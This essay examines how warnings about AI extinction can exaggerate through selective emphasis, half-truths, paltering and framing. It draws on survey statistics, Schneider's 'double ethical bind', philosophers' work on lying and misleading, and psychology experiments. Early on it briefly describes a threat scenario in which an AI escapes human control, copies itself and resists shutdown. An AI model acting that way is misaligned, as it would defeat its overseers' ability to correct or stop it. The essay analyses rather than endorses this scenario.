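# When selective emphasis in AI risk messaging becomes exaggeration

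## Warnings about AI extinction and the choice of what to say

An AI extinction warning is a public claim that advanced artificial intelligence could kill every human. It usually comes with a demand to slow, regulate or stop the research. AI researchers exchanged such warnings among themselves for years, and in September 2026 the argument reached the wider public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and many of its readers had not known that the people building these systems discuss the odds of human extinction.

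The warnings mostly describe two routes to disaster. People might use very capable AI as a weapon, for example to design a biological agent, or an AI system might escape human control, copy itself and resist every attempt to shut it down. Even if every sentence in such a warning is true, the speaker's choice of which facts to include can leave the audience believing that the danger is larger, more likely or closer than the evidence supports.

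One problem is that "doom" covers very different outcomes. Extinction means that nobody is left, while permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses control of its future for good, perhaps with billions of people still alive. The two can happen together. An essay for Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research project on technology and society, predicts both, either quickly through a rogue AI or gradually, and says this may be more likely than not. "Doom" can also mean a catastrophe that most people would survive. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts and practised forecasters considered an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. Such a catastrophe would kill over 800 million people but could leave more than seven billion alive.

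Speakers and reporters often fail to distinguish between these outcomes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, regularly appears in lists of doom estimates with a figure of 10% to 25%. But as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he was giving the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", not of extinction specifically, and he combined the risk from the AI model itself with the risk from people, organisations and states. Survey questions can also combine outcomes. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent's probability for extinction alone can be no higher than their answer to that question.

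### What kind of number an extinction estimate is

Insiders call a person's stated probability of such an outcome their p(doom). An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the share of its covered houses that burned last year, but p(doom) cannot be calculated this way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that there are no past cases and no standard method, so each estimate expresses one person's judgement about how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will cope. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has himself offered 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who produces such figures is making a "wild guess" and reporting a "gut feeling" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

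A degree of belief can still rest on good or bad reasons, and people often act sensibly on such beliefs. But a degree of belief about extinction has no track record. If humanity is still here in ten years, the person who said 10% and the person who said 0.1% can both claim to have been right. The number also means something different to the public. Inside a laboratory, as Axios put it, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of planes.

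Reporters usually encounter these beliefs as survey results, and someone has to choose which average to report. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. Suppose five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 16.2%, mostly because of the person who answered 65%. If that person had answered 15% instead, the mean would be 6.2% and the median would still be 5%.

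Those numbers are not far-fetched. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers answered the question about extinction or disempowerment, and their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, as Kauk (2026) recounts in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. A campaigner can truthfully announce that AI researchers on average see a 16% chance of disaster. A critic can truthfully announce that at least half of them said 5% or less. The two averages come apart because a minority of very high answers pulls the mean upward. Where answers bunch together they barely differ: when Kauk put the same question, word for word, to 241 large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, the median was 10.0% and the mean 10.2%. (Kauk doubts that these are independent judgements. The models probably echo what people have already published, including the polls.)

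There is one more distinction to keep hold of. An unconditional estimate is a person's probability for an outcome, all things considered. A conditional estimate is the probability of that outcome if something else happens first. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for conditional ones. If AI progress up to 2030 turns out slow, the median expert on its panel gave a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe of the size described above would happen by 2100. If progress turns out rapid, the figure was 10%. Neither is the expert's overall probability, which depends also on how likely each kind of progress is. Take a forecaster who holds exactly those two numbers, treats slow and rapid as the only possibilities, and thinks rapid progress 30% likely:

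P(catastrophe) = 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%

Someone who quotes this forecaster as saying "10%" has reported a real number and more than doubled the forecast.

A single word can add a condition to a survey question. At a public event at Harvard University, researchers asked the audience an adapted version of the 2023 question, with a parenthesis about AI advancing "unimpeded". The mean answer before the event was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the added word as one of several likely reasons for the gap between this result and the 2023 one, along with the more than two years that had passed and an audience that had chosen to come. The result doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the word.

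### Short messages

Hardly anyone outside the field meets these estimates with their definitions attached. People meet them in a handful of compact forms.

The best-known warning is a one-sentence open letter that Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI companies signed on May 30, 2023. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with work on pandemics and nuclear war, but gave no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. The letter was deliberately short, and its preamble, more than twice as long as the statement according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the worst risks and that a succinct text might open the discussion. The signatories had ranked AI extinction with nuclear war as a priority,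 but the headline on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) said scientists were warning of a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". A reader could easily take that as a comparison of how big or how likely the two dangers are.

A personal probability estimate is almost as short. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. A dated scenario tells a story. The report *AI 2027* imagines one course of events and has a year in its title. A book title has even less room. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional claim, where "it" means superhuman AI, and gives no probability. Campaign slogans are the shortest. Coxon's "gambling with our lives" came from a resignation post, but it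 would fit on a placard, and it conveys recklessness without giving odds.

Each of these warnings leaves out nearly everything, but that alone is not a fault, because any short statement has to. To explain his one figure fully, Hubinger would have to add what he counts as evidence, how he weighs it, how sure he is of the number, what he assumes about governments and rival companies, how far his colleagues disagree (they disagree a great deal), and which of their arguments he finds strongest. His post would then be as long as a paper, and whoever wrote the paper's abstract would again have to choose what to include.

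People who play the danger down also choose what to emphasize. Axios also quotes Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the fear is misplaced, calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". His remark is no more complete than Hubinger's percentage. Any brief statement requires selective emphasis, meaning the choice of which true things to say, repeat or put first and which to leave out. If selective emphasis were wrong in itself, every headline about AI would be wrong, including the calming ones.

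### Schneider's double ethical bind

Climate scientists had this argument decades earlier, and much of it was about one paragraph from an interview that Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, gave to *Discover* magazine in 1989. Schneider (1996) later reprinted the passage in full. He said that scientists owe the public the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat, but are also human beings who would like to reduce the risk of a disastrous change in the climate. For that, he said, they need broad public support, which takes a lot of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements", he said, and say little about any doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula would resolve. Each scientist had to decide on the right balance "between being effective and being honest", and he hoped that meant "being both".

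The passage does not recommend saying anything false, and the scary scenarios may all be real possibilities, but the doubt about them is left out. That omission is why the bind fits AI warnings so well.

Schneider's critics later used the passage against him. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon, who held that fears about population and resources were mistaken, wrote the back page of APS News, the newsletter of the American Physical Society. He wrote that some forecasts of doom were knowingly exaggerated or false, and he cited Schneider as evidence. Simon's version of the quotation opened with the advice that scientists "should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. It also left out the opening lines about the whole truth, the phrase "double ethical bind" and the closing hope of being both effective and honest. Simon reported the error himself, but too late to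 stop the issue, and APS News (1996) printed a correction and gave Schneider space to reply.

In that reply, Schneider showed the full passage alongside Simon's cuts and additions. He wrote that he had been complaining about a soundbite culture that forces the bind on anyone who speaks to the popular media, and he rejected the idea that good ends justify such means. His critics also always left out his remedies, which included finding metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and writing at every length, from editorials to books, so that anyone who hears the short version can look up the caveats. He also wanted scientists to tell their audiences that what can happen and how likely it is are questions for science, while what to do is a choice of values. He asked them to make clear which of their probabilities are objective and which are subjective, something few people who announce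 a p(doom) do.

Other versions are more instructive than Simon's crude invention because every word in them is Schneider's own. An editorial in the *Detroit News*, which the blog ClimateSight prints beside the original, left out the promise of the whole truth, the wish to reduce the risk of climate disaster, the bind and the final hope. In the original, "To do that" refers to reducing the risk, but in the editorial it directly follows the remark that scientists are human beings, so they appear to need publicity for its own sake. In *Google and the quote doctors*, the economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2005), traced shortened versions from writer to writer through the British press. He noticed that the copyists were sure Schneider was a dangerous scaremonger, but their best evidence came with awkward qualifications, so they dropped the qualifications and kept the dramatic part.

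Some critics objected to Schneider's statement even with the missing words restored. In *We Shouldn't Have to Choose Between Effectiveness & Honesty*, a letter to the same newsletter, Paul Roman granted that Simon had misquoted Schneider but argued that the misquotation still captured Schneider's meaning. Roman thought scientists had no alternative to being honest, and that speaking of a balance between effectiveness and honesty treats honesty as something they may trade away. Several readers of John Q agreed. One of them, a forensic scientist, said that when he testifies he has to explain the limits of his results himself, without waiting for cross-examination. In *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change*, the climate scientist Judith Curry (2011) argued that scientists face the bind only when they set out to influence the public and policy, not when they simply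 explain a new finding to a reporter.

These critics have a point about the wording. "I hope" is weaker than "we must", and a reader who wants permission to leave out the doubts can find it in the full text. Permission to state a falsehood is harder to find there, and the phrase "stretching the truth" blurs the two. Schneider was stricter later. In a television exchange shortly before his death in 2010, which Curry reproduces, he said that leaving out the better cases was as irresponsible as leaving out the worst ones. That rules out a message made only of worst cases, but it doesn't settle how much room each case should get in a one-sentence message. He left that question with his 1989 answer that no formula exists.

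The standard must therefore be looser than "say everything" and stricter than "say nothing false". It should guard against exaggeration, which means leaving an audience with a stronger belief about a danger's size, likelihood or nearness than the full evidence supports. Security scholars study a similar problem called threat inflation, which is concern beyond what a disinterested analysis would justify. Hubinger, LeCun, Schneider and the editorial writers in Detroit all chose what to emphasize, and they cannot all have misled their audiences merely by doing so, so the question is when true but one-sided emphasis exaggerates.

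## Lying, misleading and telling half the truth

The phrase "stretching the truth", which Simon wrongly attributed to Schneider, can mean either lying or misleading. Philosophers distinguish between the two, and misleading does not require a false statement.

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition: to lie is to make a statement to another person, believing it to be false, with the intention that this person believe it to be true. Under this definition, anything that fails one of its four conditions is not a lie.

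To lie, a speaker must make a statement, in words or in another agreed system of signs, such as Morse code or a nod. Someone who puts on a police uniform to fool a stranger deceives but does not lie, because wearing a uniform is not making a statement. The speaker must also believe the statement is false, whether or not it is. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to send his interrogators to the wrong place by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. The prisoner lied, although what he said was true. Someone who passes on a false extinction estimate in good faith is mistaken but not a liar. The statement must have an addressee, who can be a general audience, so a press release can contain a lie. Finally, the speaker must want the addressee to believe the statement, which is why novelists and actors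 are not liars.

Philosophers have attacked every one of these conditions, and one of the disputes matters for forecasts. Seana Shiffrin holds that people also lie when they flatly assert something without having a view on whether it is true. If a campaigner announces that AI will kill everyone by 2040 with no idea whether it will, that is a lie on Shiffrin's view but not on the traditional definition, which requires speakers to believe that what they say is false.

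Omission can be seriously wrong, but it is not lying, because a person who keeps quiet about a fact has made no statement. The exceptions are cases where everyone understands silence as a statement. In 1987, a Californian court held that a prospective juror had committed perjury by not raising his hand in response to questions, because it took the unraised hand as a "no". Some writers, including the psychologist Paul Ekman, do count deliberate concealment as lying. But then "lying" means the same as "deceiving on purpose", and we have no separate word for telling a flat falsehood.

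### How true words convey false beliefs

The classic case of misleading concerns Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop of Alexandria. In the philosopher Alex Barber's version (*Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, 2019), Athanasius was fleeing by boat and his persecutors were catching up, so he turned round and approached them in disguise. They asked whether he had seen Athanasius. He answered, "He is near; make haste and you will soon pass him." This was true, but he meant them to conclude that Athanasius was still ahead. If he had told them that Athanasius was an hour upriver, he would have lied. Later commentators said he chose his words to respect the Eighth Commandment, which forbids false witness.

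To mislead someone, then, is to lead them to a false belief without asserting anything the speaker believes to be false. Misleading has to succeed, so if the pursuers had recognised the bishop, he would only have tried to mislead them. A lie doesn't have to be believed to count as one.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how true words can mislead. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be relevant and to say enough, and they infer whatever would make that assumption true. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way an implicature. In his best-known example, a professor recommending a philosophy student writes only that the student's English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. The letter contains no criticism, but readers will conclude that the student is no good at philosophy, because a professor with something better to report would have reported it. Speakers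 can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. Athanasius could have added "in fact, you are talking to him", and his first sentence would still have been true.

What listeners fill in depends on the question they think the speaker is answering. Imagine a visitor to a gallery who tells the painter that the composition is great and the brushwork excellent. If the painter had asked what was good about the pictures, that is a straight answer. If he had asked whether she liked them, it suggests that she does, and if she doesn't, she has misled him with the same true words. (Wording can also change the impression while the facts and the question stay the same, an effect that researchers call framing.)

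The gallery example comes from *The Lying-Misleading Distinction* (2021) by the philosopher Emanuel Viebahn. He thinks the difference between lying and misleading depends on what speakers commit themselves to. He starts with another familiar case, in which a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, and knows that he was killed soon afterwards. The doctor could lie by saying "He's fine", or only mislead her by saying "I saw him yesterday and he was fine".

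On Viebahn's account, speakers commit themselves to a claim when they take on a responsibility to defend that they know it. His test is whether the speaker could consistently dismiss the challenge "Do you really know that?" A doctor who has said of someone's son "He's fine" has to defend the claim or take it back. If she has instead said that she saw him yesterday, she can reply that she never claimed he was fine today. The reply sounds pedantic, but it doesn't contradict anything she said. She still can't dismiss the question of what makes her *think* he is still well, because she did suggest that he is.

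Hedges such as "may", "possibly" and "I think" are common in warnings about AI, and they lower a speaker's commitment to a claim. A speaker who says that AI "may" kill everyone needs reasons for taking the possibility seriously, but doesn't have to show that they know it will happen.

By Viebahn's test, a person can also lie without making a false statement in the narrow sense. A man who knows that John has no car and asks "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?" has only asked a question, but he cannot consistently deny that he presented John's owning a Mercedes as fact. The same would apply to "Did you know that most AI researchers expect extinction?"

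Other philosophers doubt that the line is so clear. Jessica Pepp points out that someone could ask the second doctor how she knows that nothing terrible happened to the son today, and thinks the doctor could not dismiss the question. In response, Viebahn imagines a doctor who has heard nothing since yesterday and says the same words honestly. She could naturally reply that she doesn't know, and that this is why she spoke only about yesterday. He argues that if this reply is consistent for her, it is also consistent for the insincere doctor. He grants that people judge such cases differently, and asks for data on their judgements.

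### Half-truths and silence

People often call a misleading true statement "partially true", but the phrase has two meanings. Haack (2011), in *The Whole Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, distinguishes being true in part from being part of the truth. "Hinton has warned about AI and thinks extinction is certain" is true in part, since the first half is right and the second is wrong. "Hinton has offered a figure as high as 20%" is part of the truth, since it is accurate but leaves out that he gave a range starting at 10% and that he calls such figures wild guesses.

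A half-truth belongs with the second example, because it is a true statement that misleads by leaving out something the audience needs to understand it correctly. Omission alone does not make a statement a half-truth, since every short statement leaves something out. The textbook chapter LibreTexts' *Telling Only Half the Truth* defines the term too broadly, as any use of selected information to sway someone's opinion, which would make all advocacy a collection of half-truths. Its own example fits the narrower definition better. An advertisement says truthfully that a lozenge "fights bad breath", and readers assume that the lozenge gets rid of bad breath or fights it better than other products do. The advertisement is misleading because it omits the information that would have prevented this false conclusion.

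American securities law uses a version of this definition. Rule 10b-5(b) forbids companies to make untrue statements about material facts, those that matter to investors. It also forbids them to leave out a material fact if the omission would make their statements misleading in the circumstances. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) that the rule does not cover pure silence.

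Macquarie owned a subsidiary that stored fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%, according to LexPlug's case summary, *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P*. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a 0.5% cap on sulphur in ships' fuel, starting in 2020, which threatened demand for that oil. Investors led by Moab Partners sued, arguing that a separate regulation had required Macquarie to disclose such known trends and uncertainties. A district court dismissed the case, an appeals court revived it, and the Supreme Court unanimously set aside the appeals court's decision, according to the National Law Review.

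The Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions. It defined a pure omission as saying nothing when the circumstances give the silence no special meaning. Investors cannot sue over a pure omission under this rule, even if another regulation required disclosure. The Court held that the investors' reading ignored the rule's words "statements made" and turned a ban on fraud into a general duty to disclose. Investors can still sue when a missing fact makes something the company did say misleading.

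Under this rule, a statement about AI risk is a half-truth if its audience, in the circumstances, needed a missing fact to avoid being misled by it. An AI company that publishes nothing about extinction has therefore told no half-truth, though its silence may be wrong for other reasons. It has told one if it publishes a page on what its staff think of the risk and leaves out the most worried third of them. The comparison has limits, since the rule protects investors from fraud and no one is required to file regular reports on extinction risk.

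The law of perjury is more lenient. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), which Barber discusses, a lawyer asked a witness whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The witness answered that his company had once had one in Zurich. That was true, but he had also had an account of his own. The Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it misleads, and that the lawyer has to notice the evasion and ask again. Barber finds this concession peculiar. It is a poor model for public warnings, because someone who reads a headline cannot question its author.

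### "Some experts put the risk of extinction as high as 50%"

Campaigners and reporters often use sentences like this. Suppose the speaker can name three researchers who have said 50%, but also knows that the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%.

The speaker is asserting only that more than one expert has put the risk of extinction at 50%, not that most experts or the speaker agree. Since the speaker believes that assertion, the sentence is not a lie by the traditional definition. It would be one if the speaker knew that the three researchers gave their figure for extinction *or* permanent disempowerment, because the speaker would then be asserting something they believed to be false about what the researchers said.

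The sentence implies different things depending on the question it answers. If someone has asked how far apart the experts are, the speaker has given one end of the range, and the listener will expect to hear the other. If someone has asked how likely AI is to kill us, listeners will assume the figure is a relevant answer and probably conclude that many experts are somewhere near 50% and that a reasonable person should be too. They can infer from "as high as" that lower estimates exist, but not how much lower or how many people hold them. This conclusion is an implicature by Grice's cancellation test, because the speaker could add "though the typical answer in a large survey was 5%" without contradiction.

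If a critic asks how the speaker knows that the risk is anywhere near 50%, the speaker can consistently reply, "I didn't say it was. I said some experts think so." That reply wouldn't work if the critic asked for the experts' names, because the speaker did assert that they exist. It also wouldn't work if the critic asked why the speaker *thinks* 50% is a fair guide to the danger, because the speaker suggested that it was and should give a reason.

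The half-truth test gives different results for different audiences. Leaflet readers who want to know how much danger they are in need the 5%, or a similar figure, to interpret the 50%. Researchers at a seminar already know the 5%, so the same sentence doesn't give them a false belief. This also applies to "some experts put the risk below 1%".

### Whether misleading is better than lying

Philosophers usually hold that, other things being equal, someone who has to choose between lying and misleading should mislead. Most people who hear about the doctor think it would be better for her to say that she saw the son yesterday.

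One long tradition holds that lying is worse than misleading because lies damage language. Montaigne wrote that people are tied to one another only by their word, and Kant that a liar destroys the fellowship that makes conversation worthwhile. Shiffrin develops this idea, arguing that people who want to treat one another morally need a way to tell each other exactly what they think, want and promise, and that only explicit words are precise and authoritative enough for that. On her view, lying is wrong in a way that other deceptions are not because it corrupts this channel.

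Jennifer Saul, a philosopher of language, disagrees. In Barber's reconstruction of her argument, the difference between lying and misleading could matter only because of the outcome, the motive or the method. The outcome is the same false belief and the motive is the same wish to deceive. Only the method differs, and choosing misleading words over false ones is like choosing a knife over a gun. Someone who has decided to deceive may as well "just go ahead and lie". (She makes exceptions, for example for testimony under oath.)

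Barber agrees with Saul that lying is no worse than misleading, but thinks that the method someone uses to get a result can still matter morally. Taking your neighbour's bicycle in the night is much worse than asking for it, even if you end up with the bicycle either way, because theft breaks a rule on which the practice of ownership depends. Deceptive speech can break a similar rule, the one that lets people rely on what others openly tell them. A false hint breaks that rule just as a lie does, though it is easier to deny. Barber compares two shoplifters, one who disables the security tag and one who drops things into his bag and pleads absent-mindedness if anyone stops him. The second has a better excuse ready, but his theft is no less wrong.

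Barber therefore proposes asking whether speech is dishonest, which he defines as expressing something one knows to be untrue, either by stating it or by hinting at it. To express something, a speaker must intend the audience to recognise that they are conveying it. If I tell you "I never realised we have foxes" when I know that there are none, I am dishonest. If I scatter your rubbish at night so that you will blame foxes, I have deceived you but expressed nothing. A true statement can also mislead without being dishonest in this sense. Barber imagines a man who believes that all philosophers are obnoxious. Someone who wants to keep him away from a party truthfully tells him that the host is a charming philosopher. The speaker intends him to conclude that the host is obnoxious, but has not expressed that claim.

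Viebahn answers Saul differently, saying her argument overlooks the fact that liars commit themselves to the falsehood and misleaders do not. In earlier work with Felix Timmermann, he argued that this difference sometimes makes misleading better than lying, sometimes makes it worse, and sometimes does not matter.

For extinction warnings, Barber's question is more useful than asking whether anyone lied, because under it careful wording doesn't excuse a misleading hint. The answer depends on which claim the speaker hints at. Nobody knows that the risk of extinction is not 50%, so a speaker who hints that it is may be overconfident without being dishonest in Barber's sense. But surveys record what most experts have said, so a speaker who has read them and hints that 50% is a typical expert view expresses something they know to be untrue.

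### The paltering experiments

Psychologists use the old word "paltering" for the deliberate use of true statements to create a false impression, and have tested how both the speaker and the listener judge it. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), the behavioural scientist Todd Rogers said that paltering has the same effect as lying, but that palterers may not feel as deceptive as liars do. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports the full set of studies, which dealt with negotiation.

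In a pilot study, 184 executives on a Harvard negotiation course were asked how often they misled people. 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21% said the same of outright lies. Asked whether they were being honest when they paltered, 32% said yes, compared with 5% for lying. These figures should be treated with caution because one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, later faced accusations of falsifying data in other research, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her collaborators report who collected which data, three of the other four authors say she was involved in collecting the executives' answers. The same three say she had no part in collecting data for the main experiments (the fourth did not know).

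One experiment measured whether people would give up an advantage to avoid lying. The researchers asked 550 people online to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. Half the participants could either tell the truth or lie ("This car has never had problems"). The other half could either tell the truth or palter, by saying that the car drives smoothly and had started without trouble the week before at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. A sale was worth a one-dollar bonus, and the chance of making one was 30% for telling the truth, 60% for paltering and 80% for lying. Even so, 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the ethics of the palter at 4.05 on average and the lie at 2.12.

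Another experiment looked at the listener's side of the conversation. In face-to-face negotiations, 80 students played the owner of a piece of land that was worth far more for commercial building than for housing. The buyer, who worked for the researchers, secretly planned to build commercially. When the student asked about the buyer's plans, the buyer admitted the commercial plan, lied that the land was for housing, or paltered by saying "We have only ever developed residential property before." Afterwards the students wrote down the lowest price they would accept. They then learned the buyer's real plan and rated the buyer's honesty from 1 to 7.

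| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price accepted | Honesty rating after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter worked almost as well as the lie, and the sellers resented it almost as much. The table shows no statistically significant differences between the two, though a study of 80 people could easily miss a modest one. An online version with 155 participants gave similar results. Participants rated the lie 4.61, the palter 4.30 and the honest answer 3.24 on a scale where higher meant less ethical, and they trusted the palterer about as little as the liar.

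In two further experiments, Rogers and colleagues found that people who paltered judged what they had done to be significantly more moral than their targets did. The researchers attribute this to palterers thinking about whether their words were true, while targets think about what they were led to believe. In a last experiment, people judged a palter more harshly when it answered a direct question than when the speaker volunteered it.

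Negotiators have money at stake and face a single opponent, so these findings don't measure how the public responds to warnings. Still, a campaigner who says "some experts put the risk as high as 50%" will probably feel more honest than they seem to readers who come across the 5% figure. The finding about direct questions is another reason to be careful in interviews, where someone has just asked how likely extinction is.

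### Misleading without meaning to

A palterer knows that the impression is false, and so does anyone who is dishonest in Barber's sense. But someone can also mislead with a true statement without knowing that it gives a false impression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that she has misled him but not deceived him, because they reserve "deceive" for what people do on purpose.

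The same can happen to an honest AI researcher who thinks extinction is about as likely as not and whose closest colleagues mostly agree. Suppose a reporter asks her how likely it is, and she answers that some experts put the risk as high as 50%. She thinks this fairly describes expert opinion, and it doesn't occur to her to mention a survey she half remembers. This would be an unintentional omission, which *On Partial Truths in Science*, Gęgotek's commentary on Haack, lists alongside deliberate omissions among the reasons why scientific statements give only part of the truth.

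She has not lied, paltered or been dishonest, nor has she inflated the threat under definitions that require a speaker to exaggerate knowingly. Her answer is still a half-truth, because that depends on what the audience needed to hear, not on what the speaker intended. The reporter's readers now have the same mistaken idea of what experts think as if she had misled them deliberately. To find out whether her answer exaggerated, we would have to compare what those readers came to believe with the evidence, regardless of whether she was sincere.

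## Framing: the same facts, a different impression

Framing affects what an audience believes even when nobody disputes the facts. Researchers use the word for two different things. In equivalence framing, the speaker states the same quantity in different words. For example, an operation that kills one patient in ten is also one that nine in ten survive. In emphasis framing, the speaker brings different considerations forward, such as by discussing AI as a threat to jobs instead of a threat to human survival. A listener who can do the arithmetic can turn one equivalence frame into the other, but can't work out the risk of extinction from a discussion of job losses.

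The best-known test of equivalence framing comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). The two psychologists asked people to imagine a disease outbreak that would kill 600 Americans if nobody acted. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although saving 200 out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die.

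Psychologists still disagree about the reason. David Mandel found in 2014 that the effect disappeared when the text said that "exactly" 200 people would be saved or "exactly" 400 would die, which suggests that some readers had taken "200" to mean at least 200. If so, they were inferring facts from the wording, much as the readers of Grice's recommendation letter did, and a frame can create a false belief as well as a different mood.

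Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley published a standard experiment on emphasis framing in 1997. They showed students one of two television news reports about the same Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. One report treated the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the free-speech report were more willing to let the Klan hold rallies and speeches, and the researchers traced the difference mainly to how much importance the students gave to public order.

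This effect is not necessarily exaggeration, because a person can come to care more about a danger without believing that it is larger, more likely or nearer than they had thought. A message that makes people think about extinction for the first time may only change their priorities. It exaggerates if it also pushes their beliefs about the danger beyond what the evidence supports.

### Percentages and odds

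The Forecasting Research Institute found that changing the format of an extinction estimate can change its size, though it should not. In 2022 the institute ran a forecasting tournament for experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions), and it also surveyed the public. Its research director describes the survey in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

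The institute first asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. It then asked the same group again, this time showing them ten events with their probabilities and requiring an answer in the form "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

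| Median estimate for 2100 | First survey | "1 in X", after seeing the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000 (30 million divided by 50), though nobody had given the respondents a new fact or argument about AI. By contrast, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the tournament discussed the risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views.

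However, the public survey changed both the answer format and the examples shown to respondents. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give some people the rare events with percentages, and others everyday events, such as rolling a five, with odds. In a follow-up, the institute removed the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger told 80,000 Hours that these people might have a poor sense of small probabilities, or might just be trying to say that they think the risk is very low.

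If they only meant "very low", then "1 in 30 million" is hardly an estimate. The 2% is also doubtful, because someone who thinks in whole percentages has almost nothing below 1% to choose from. In another American survey, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, the most common answer for AI was around 1%, while the median was 15%. Some of those who said 1% may have meant one in a hundred and others one in a billion. The same confusion also produces high estimates. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at perhaps 15%.

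Nobody had tried the odds format on the experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it was probably smaller for tournament participants because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even if the effect were a thousand times smaller, it would still be a factor of 600.

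A campaigner could therefore say that the public puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in fifty, and a lobbyist could say one in thirty million. Both would be quoting the same people accurately. Since there is no good reason to think either figure is what those people really believe, quoting only one makes public opinion seem more settled than it is.

### The plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing

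Campaigners often illustrate a 10% risk with something people can picture. In a 2023 *New York Times* essay, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers whether they would board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison in Axios with an aircraft maker's head of safety is similar, but in that scenario Boeing also doesn't know how to make its next generation of planes safe.

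The comparison is right about the stakes. A 10% risk looks small, and Khan's 15% can seem optimistic. Most people don't grasp what a one-in-ten chance of losing everything means until they imagine sitting in the plane. The comparison is also right about how someone who holds the belief should act. Expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, wherever the probability comes from, so a person who sincerely puts extinction at 10% has as much reason to avoid it as someone who got the same figure by observing one disaster in every ten attempts. The comparison even understates one part of the problem, because people can't opt out of the risk from AI as they can opt out of a flight.

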